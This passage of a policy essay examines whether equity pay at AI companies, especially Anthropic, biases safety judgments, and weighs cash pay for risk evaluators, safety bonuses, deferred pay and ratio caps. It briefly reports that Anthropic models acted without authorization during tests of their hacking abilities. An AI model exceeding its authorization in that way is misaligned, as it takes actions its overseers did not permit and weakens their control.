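The forgone equity is good evidence that he meant what he said, since a person who wanted attention could have waited until November and received the equity too. It is weaker evidence about how equity affects speech. He still owned OpenAI shares, which may have made the sacrifice affordable. Those shares also gave him a reason not to harm the industry as a whole, and he criticized OpenAI anyway. He had no vested Anthropic shares when he spoke, which fits the theory that people speak more freely without equity, but one case can't establish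 it.

He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". He thought colleagues were sometimes too afraid of OpenAI and China, and that this fear helped justify pushing ahead. None of these complaints is about greed, so a pay cap would do little to address them.

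Two managers who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Senior people usually hold more shares, so if equity kept everyone quiet, one might expect them to express less concern. But they also know more about the models, and many joined when there was less money to be made.

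An Anthropic employee probably risks very little by warning about extinction, because the company does it too. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), and Anthropic told prospective shareholders that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Hubinger took a bigger risk by criticizing his own employer in his own field. Two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, he added that it does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one.

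### *Pacing the Frontier*

The largest public statement by people with equity in AI companies is *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter on slowing automated AI development. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed it. By September, according to Nolan, it had more than 1,300 signers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) had announced on June 1 that it had confidentially filed papers for a possible listing, so the Anthropic employees who signed knew that their shares might soon be easy to sell.

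The letter shows that equity doesn't stop people from asking for a slowdown. But a signature is cheap even for someone rich in shares. Suppose an engineer has $10 million in stock, a government slowdown would halve its value, and her signature raises the chance of a slowdown by one in 100,000. Her expected loss is

$10 million × 0.5 × 0.00001 = $50

Suppose the same engineer writes a safety report that would delay her company's next release and lower the share price by 1 percent. That would cost her $100,000, or 2,000 times as much. If equity discourages caution, it should do so mainly when one person's judgment can affect the share price, which the letter doesn't test. A slowdown would also apply to her company's rivals, so it might not reduce the value of her shares.

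### Restricted models, a dropped commitment and a hostile statement

In several decisions, Anthropic has appeared willing to lose money for its principles. It limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity, because of safety concerns. It also refused to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose, since that could include mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and lost government contracts as a result. After its models acted without authorization during tests of their hacking abilities, it took steps to pause training while it investigated.

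The cost of these decisions is unclear. Axios notes that Anthropic's Claude app topped American app store charts after the dispute with the military. When the company released Mythos 5.2 to approved organizations in November 2026, it sold the same underlying model to everyone else as Fable 5.2, with stronger safeguards. Such a restriction may reduce danger considerably while losing only some sales.

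Amodei called for an industry slowdown in September. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed laws that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators in its offices but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. This position is reasonable if a company that paused alone would fall behind, but it also means Anthropic has given up little so far by supporting a slowdown.

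The main evidence on the other side is the change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The company had pledged not to train its AI beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 and blamed competitive pressure and the lack of regulation, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The pledge was the closest Anthropic had come to promising the sacrifice described in its interview question, which is to accept a large loss for the sake of safety even if nobody else does.

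On November 18, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the dropped pledge. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. That number proves little, because the signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, and they may have had different reasons to embarrass Anthropic. The prospectus is better support for the charge. Mowshowitz describes self-improving AI as the core of its business plan, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

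### Separating pay from everything else

Anthropic dropped its pledge in the same month that investors valued it at $380 billion. Wealth may have made the company less careful, but the rising valuation also came with other pressures. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, mostly from people who expect a return. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by November the company had also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing. That is nearly four times the value of all the staff's options and awards. A company with such commitments would have a strong reason to keep selling new models even if it paid everyone the same salary and gave nobody shares.

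Cameron reports that private funding rounds in 2025 had probably already made the founders billionaires, so the change in policy did not coincide with their becoming rich. The restrictions on Mythos do not show that staff wealth is harmless, because a poorer company might have restricted it either more or less tightly. OpenAI is not a useful comparison, because it had a profit cap until October 2025 and faced the same race.

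A comparison within Anthropic would be more informative. Because the company makes the same offer to everyone at a given level, people who join just before a funding round can, by luck, end up with much larger stakes than those who join just after. An engineer who received $2 million in shares just before the round that valued the company at $965 billion would soon have had more than $4 million, while a colleague who joined at the same level a few weeks later would have started with $2 million. The two probably joined for similar reasons, so if the earlier hires then raised fewer objections before releases or rated the same dangers as less serious, their larger stakes would be a likely cause. Anthropic presumably has the records to check this, but it would have to compare many such pairs, and the results would cover engineers, not the founders who make the largest decisions.

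## Proposals for paying the people who judge AI risk

An AI company could change how it pays its risk evaluators, the staff who test a model for dangers and advise on whether to release it, without changing anyone else's pay. In 2024 people concerned about AI safety began discussing a simple way to do this, paying evaluators in cash instead of equity. The idea is probably worth its cost, because evaluators are few and people with a stake in an approval seem to rate risks lower. But the executives who make the final decision would still hold as much equity as before. The main alternatives are bonuses tied to safety, deferred pay and a cap on pay ratios, all of which are harder to design well.

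### Cash instead of equity

The argument for paying evaluators in cash rather than equity depends on the assumptions that evaluators can affect releases, that releases affect the share price, and that holding equity biases their judgment.

Evaluators have some influence, since OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own tests. But they usually advise executives, who make the decision. Paying evaluators in cash therefore does the most good where executives cannot easily waive the consequences of a bad test result.

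A delay plausibly lowers the share price, but there is little public evidence on how much. If investors fear an accident, a delay could instead raise the price, which would give evaluators who hold shares a financial reason to be careful. That incentive would still not account for most of the harm to people outside the company.

The best evidence of bias comes from the Indian loan officers, who rated applicants as safer when they earned a bonus for each approval, even though the ratings did not affect their pay. Their bonus depended directly on each decision, while a single report by an AI evaluator may barely move the share price. But the officers stood to gain only a few rupees per loan, and an evaluator may own shares worth $10 million. The direction of the bias seems fairly well supported, but its size at an AI company is unknown.

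Cost is a weak objection if the rule covers only evaluators. Suppose each evaluator receives $600,000 a year in shares. Replacing those shares with cash for 50 evaluators would cost $30 million a year, which is very little for a company like Anthropic, which has committed $895.4 billion to computing. Doing the same for 1,000 technical staff would cost $600 million a year.

Growth in the share price is a bigger problem for paying evaluators in cash. Ignoring new share issues, $600,000 of Anthropic shares from March 2025 would have been worth about $14 million at the offer price in November 2026, while an evaluator who took cash would still have $600,000. The company could pay her a fixed premium, but it could not promise to match the rise without tying her pay to the share price again. Some evaluators would probably move to engineering jobs at the same company. If a company removed the shares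 without replacing them, safety work would pay much less than work on making models more capable.

A rule that evaluators be paid in cash also has to cover the shares they already own and any they buy. An engineer who moves to the evaluation team with $10 million in vested shares would have to sell them first, and at a private company she might wait a year for a tender offer. At a listed company, an evaluator could use her cash pay to buy its shares unless her contract forbade it.

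### Whether shares make a warning more believable

Some people see an advantage in evaluators who own shares. Such an evaluator gives up money when she recommends a delay, so her colleagues can see that she means it. They may also listen more readily to someone who has the same financial stake as they do than to someone who seems to be an opponent.

Supporters of paying evaluators in cash reply that a company should respond to a risk report by rules agreed in advance, however loyal the evaluator seems. That would be better, but companies can abandon such rules. Anthropic dropped its pledge about training more capable models and blamed competitive pressure, so evaluators will probably still have to persuade people.

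The objection also covers only warnings, not approvals. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous. An evaluator with shares is slow to object, so she approves 30 percent of the dangerous models but never objects to a safe one. An evaluator paid in cash approves only 10 percent of the dangerous models but objects to 10 percent of the safe ones.

| | Evaluator with shares | Evaluator on cash |
|---|---|---|
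| Share of her warnings that are correct | 100% | 50% |
| Share of the models she approves that are dangerous | 3.2% | 1.2% |

Colleagues would have good reason to take the shareholder's warnings more seriously. But the public is exposed to the models that evaluators approve, and the models she approves would be dangerous more than twice as often as those approved by an evaluator without shares. The error rates are only illustrative, but if owning shares makes an evaluator slower to object, it should generally make her warnings more credible and her approvals less credible.

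### What cash leaves in place

An evaluator paid in cash rather than shares can still lose her job over a blunt report. Suppose she earns $900,000, thinks the report carries a 5 percent risk of dismissal, and would earn $600,000 a year less for three years if dismissed. Her expected loss is $90,000. A colleague with $10 million in shares would lose $100,000 if the report delayed a release and lowered the share price by 1 percent. Paying evaluators in cash removes the loss on shares but not the risk of dismissal, and a generous salary increases the amount they would lose if dismissed.

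A company could promise two years' pay to any evaluator it dismisses, which would equal the $1.8 million she stands to lose. The promise would need an exception for serious misconduct, and the dispute over OpenAI's three dismissals in October 2026 shows how much it matters who defines misconduct. Directors without a financial stake could decide what counts as misconduct, much as OpenAI's 2019 rule reserved some votes for such directors.

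A bolder version of the proposal would pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then award them a very large prize. Only people with other income could take such a job. Evaluators would also go unpaid when a company acted on their warning and prevented the event that would have proved them right.

### Rewarding what a company can measure

A company could keep equity and add a bonus for safety, but this can backfire. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides her effort among several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure well. A bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others.

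An evaluator on a flat salary might spend 20 hours a week running standard tests and 20 looking for dangers that nobody has listed. Both tasks are necessary, so suppose the value of her work is the product of the hours she spends on each, or 20 × 20 = 400. If the company starts paying her for each test she completes, she might spend 40 hours on tests and only five on the search. She would then work five more hours a week, but the value of her work would fall by half, to 40 × 5 = 200.

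If an evaluator finds running tests and searching for risks equally tiring, she will divide her time between them only when an extra hour of either earns her the same amount. The company can't measure the search, so it earns no bonus, and the bonus for tests must also be zero if the company wants her to do both. Holmstrom and Milgrom can therefore explain why an employer might pay a fixed salary even when it has good measures of some of the work. Their explanation assumes that people will do a reasonable amount without a bonus, which seems likely for those who chose to work on safety.

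Splitting jobs also works better in the model, with some people doing the measurable work for bonuses and others doing the rest for a salary. This is an argument for paying evaluators differently from engineers. Shares reward whatever raises the share price, not standard tests in particular, and an undiscovered danger does not lower that price.

### Injury bonuses and the Texas City explosion

Factories and building sites have tried safety bonuses for decades. *Workplace Safety and Health*, a 2012 review by the US Government Accountability Office, gives the example of a $100 bonus for workers who report no injuries in a year. Several experts told the agency that such rewards may discourage people from reporting injuries, especially when the injury is easy to hide or when a whole team would lose its bonus. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a research review, describes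 a team bonus in which a group of drivers with 30 cars started the year with 6,000 Swedish kronor, lost 100 or 200 for each accident, and spent the remainder together on something like a party or a trip. A driver who hid a minor accident would have left the group with more money to spend.

The evidence that bonuses reduce reporting is weak. Of the 26 studies GAO reviewed, only two tested whether safety bonuses affect reporting, and neither found an effect. Both relied on workers' perceptions, so their results are inconclusive.

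A later survey of 1,020 apprentice carpenters, *Safety, incentives, and the reporting of work-related injuries among union carpenters* (2013), found that 58 percent worked where there were rewards for safety or penalties for injury. According to Safety+Health's *Fear of discipline may discourage injury reporting*, the researchers found no link between rewards and reporting, but reporting was 50 percent less common where employers disciplined injured workers. In a survey of 135 construction workers, described in Safety+Health's *What keeps construction workers from reporting injuries?*, 27 percent admitted failing to report an injury. Some feared losing a prize, but others thought the injury was minor or feared that nobody would hire them again. Bonuses evidently deter some people from reporting, but the threat of punishment seems to deter more.

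For AI companies, what they measure may matter more than under-reporting. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* found that managers had focused mainly on personal injuries and paid very little attention to preventing catastrophic accidents. Insurance Journal (2012) reports that contract workers there had just returned from a lunch celebrating their excellent injury record. On the day of the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, company officials were on the rig partly to congratulate the crew on having no lost-time injuries.

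*Risky Rewards*, a book on company bonuses and safety, says that personal injuries and major accidents come from different hazards, and that many managers assumed attention to one would also prevent the other. An AI company could make the same mistake. It could reduce offensive or inaccurate answers every quarter, and pay bonuses for doing so, without learning whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

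A company can instead reward people for pointing out hazards. This avoids rewarding silence, though it may produce many trivial reports. The general culture probably matters more than either kind of bonus. In 16 of 21 studies that GAO reviewed, a good safety culture was associated with safer behavior, fewer injuries or more reporting, although many of these studies relied on workers' memories.

### Microsoft's security score

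Microsoft has linked executive pay to security since 2024, after hackers broke into officials' email accounts and then those of its own leaders. Quartz quotes a criticism that Microsoft's culture "deprioritized enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management." Chief executive Satya Nadella asked the board to cut his bonus to acknowledge his responsibility. Fortune (2024) reports that the board reduced it from $10.66 million to $5.2 million. The board also added security to the bonus formula for the following year.

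Security plays a small role in the formula. It determined 10 percent of Nadella's cash bonus, according to Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement, an annual filing that covers executive pay. His target bonus was three times his $2.5 million salary, so the target for the security portion was $750,000. The board scored that portion at 140 percent, which raised it to $1.05 million. His total pay that year was $96.4 million, including $84.2 million in stock awards, according to HRD's *Microsoft CEO's pay hits $96.4 million in FY25*.

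A score of zero for security would therefore have cut the chief executive's pay by about 1.1 percent, and a 1.25 percent rise in the value of his stock awards would have made up for it. Those awards depended on growth in revenue from cloud computing, consumer services and Xbox, adjusted for shareholders' returns. The pay cut he had requested in 2024 was more than five times as large as the loss from a zero. A board that can decide how to respond to a serious failure may do more than a formula, though in this case the chief executive asked for the cut himself.

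Microsoft's board judged Nadella on the company's security work, such as devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to it, rather than on the number of breaches. This gives nobody a reason to hide a breach, but a company can do a lot of security work and still be easy to attack. In fiscal 2026 Nadella's pay fell to $90.6 million. A drop in Xbox revenue helped lower his cash bonus, according to *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'* (Constantin, 2026). An AI company that copied this design would need to give safety a much larger weight, or include it in the stock awards, before the reward for safety could compete with the reward for growth.

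### Deferred pay at an AI company

Deferral could cover the executives and engineers who approve a release as well as the evaluators. Banks have used it with mixed results. Listed American companies have to recover some executive pay when they correct serious errors in their accounts, and the cover page of Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) has a box for such corrections. But a company can release a dangerous model without any error in its accounts, so an AI company would have to write its own rule.

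A company could hold back 40 percent of the bonuses and share grants of everyone who helps approve a release, convert the shares to cash, and leave the money with an outside trustee for five years. The company would then not have to recover money from people who had already spent it.

Someone must decide whether a harm occurred and who was responsible. Executives are a poor choice, because their own pay would be at stake and they could use the power against critics. An outside panel would be better if neither management nor shareholders could remove its members. It should judge conduct as well as outcomes, because if staff lost money after every serious incident, they would have a reason to hide incidents, as the carpenters apparently did where employers punished injuries. The panel could cancel pay only for those who hid a danger or ignored a clear warning, and spare anyone who had reported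 the danger before the release.

The right length of the wait depends on how quickly harms appear. Bad loans can take years to show, and so may a model's dangers. If half of all harms came to light within two years, and the rest at the same steady rate, the share that appeared within T years would be

1 − 0.5^(T/2)

which is 65 percent after three years, 82 percent after five and 91 percent after seven. A longer wait catches more harms but probably has less effect on what people do today.

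The amount also has to be large. Let D be the money held back from an employee, p the probability that a release causes harm for which she would be responsible, s the chance that the harm appears in time, and G what she gains from the release. Deferral discourages her from approving when

psD > G

If the company holds back $2 million for five years and the risk is 2 percent, her expected loss is about $33,000. If the release would add 1 percent to the value of her $10 million in other shares, she would gain $100,000 and still have a reason to approve it. The company would have to hold back about $6.1 million to offset that gain, so deferral would work better if the company also granted her less equity.

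The scheme needs a separate rule for people who resign. Forfeiting their deferred pay would give them another reason to stay and keep quiet. But if they received it all at once, they could approve a dangerous model and then leave with the money. The best arrangement is probably to pay them on the original schedule and let only the panel cancel payments, but never because of their criticism. A rival company could still weaken the scheme by promising to reimburse recruits for any pay they lose.

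### A ratio cap that counts shares

It is unclear whether any leading AI company has published a ratio cap. The best-known limits on pay at these companies, OpenAI's former profit cap and Anthropic's fixed levels, are not ratio caps.

A ratio cap would limit gains from equity only if it counted shares at their value when they vest or when people sell them. In the earlier example of a company whose shares rise twentyfold, the assistant makes $600,000 over four years, so a seven-to-one cap on total gains would limit everyone to $4.2 million. The early engineer would receive that instead of $11.2 million.

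The cap would also have to include contractors, or the company could avoid it by giving its lowest-paid jobs to them. Counting a contractor who earns $30,000 a year would reduce the limit to $840,000 over four years, less than the engineer's salary alone. At Anthropic, even if the lowest-paid employee had gained $1 million, a seven-to-one cap would allow only $7 million. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 of the company's 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million. The company could hardly take back shares that employees already own, so a cap adopted now would mainly affect newer staff.

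Under a cap of this kind, sharing equity with the lowest-paid staff is fairer to them but gives capped engineers more reason to want a higher share price. If the price doubled again, the assistant's total would rise to $800,000 and the engineer's limit to $5.6 million. The engineer would gain $1.4 million, compared with $10 million without a cap, so her interest in a higher price would be much weaker but would not disappear. If the assistant had no shares, the limit would stay at $2.8 million and the engineer would gain nothing.

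The people most likely to leave are researchers whom rivals want and who have years of vesting left. The most skilled members left the kibbutzim, and California's city managers quit much more often after pay cuts of about 7 percent, whereas the engineer would lose 62.5 percent. Those who cared most about the mission might stay, and so would people with few other offers.

### How the designs compare

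The table marks each expected effect by whether it rests on evidence or on argument. All the evidence comes from outside AI companies.

| Design | Retention | Risk appetite | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for evaluators | Harder to keep them when shares are rising (argument) | Less biased ratings (evidence from loan officers, on a different kind of reward) | No loss on shares from a warning, but still a risk of dismissal (argument) |
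| Bonus for few incidents | Little effect (argument) | Attention moves from rare disasters to what the company counts (evidence from BP, single cases) | Some people hide incidents (mixed evidence from surveys) |
| Safety score in executives' bonuses | Little effect (argument) | Weak unless the score decides much more of their pay (argument from Microsoft's figures) | Depends on whether the board rewards openness (argument) |
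| Deferred pay with clawback | May make executives harder to keep (some evidence from banks); ties staff down if leavers forfeit it (argument) | Perhaps more care, but less as the wait grows (mixed evidence from banks and an experiment) | Fewer reports if incidents alone trigger it (evidence from injured workers) |
| Ratio cap that counts shares | Loses people with the best outside offers (evidence from kibbutzim and California cities) | Weaker interest in a higher share price (argument) | Less money to lose by speaking, but the same risk of dismissal (argument) |
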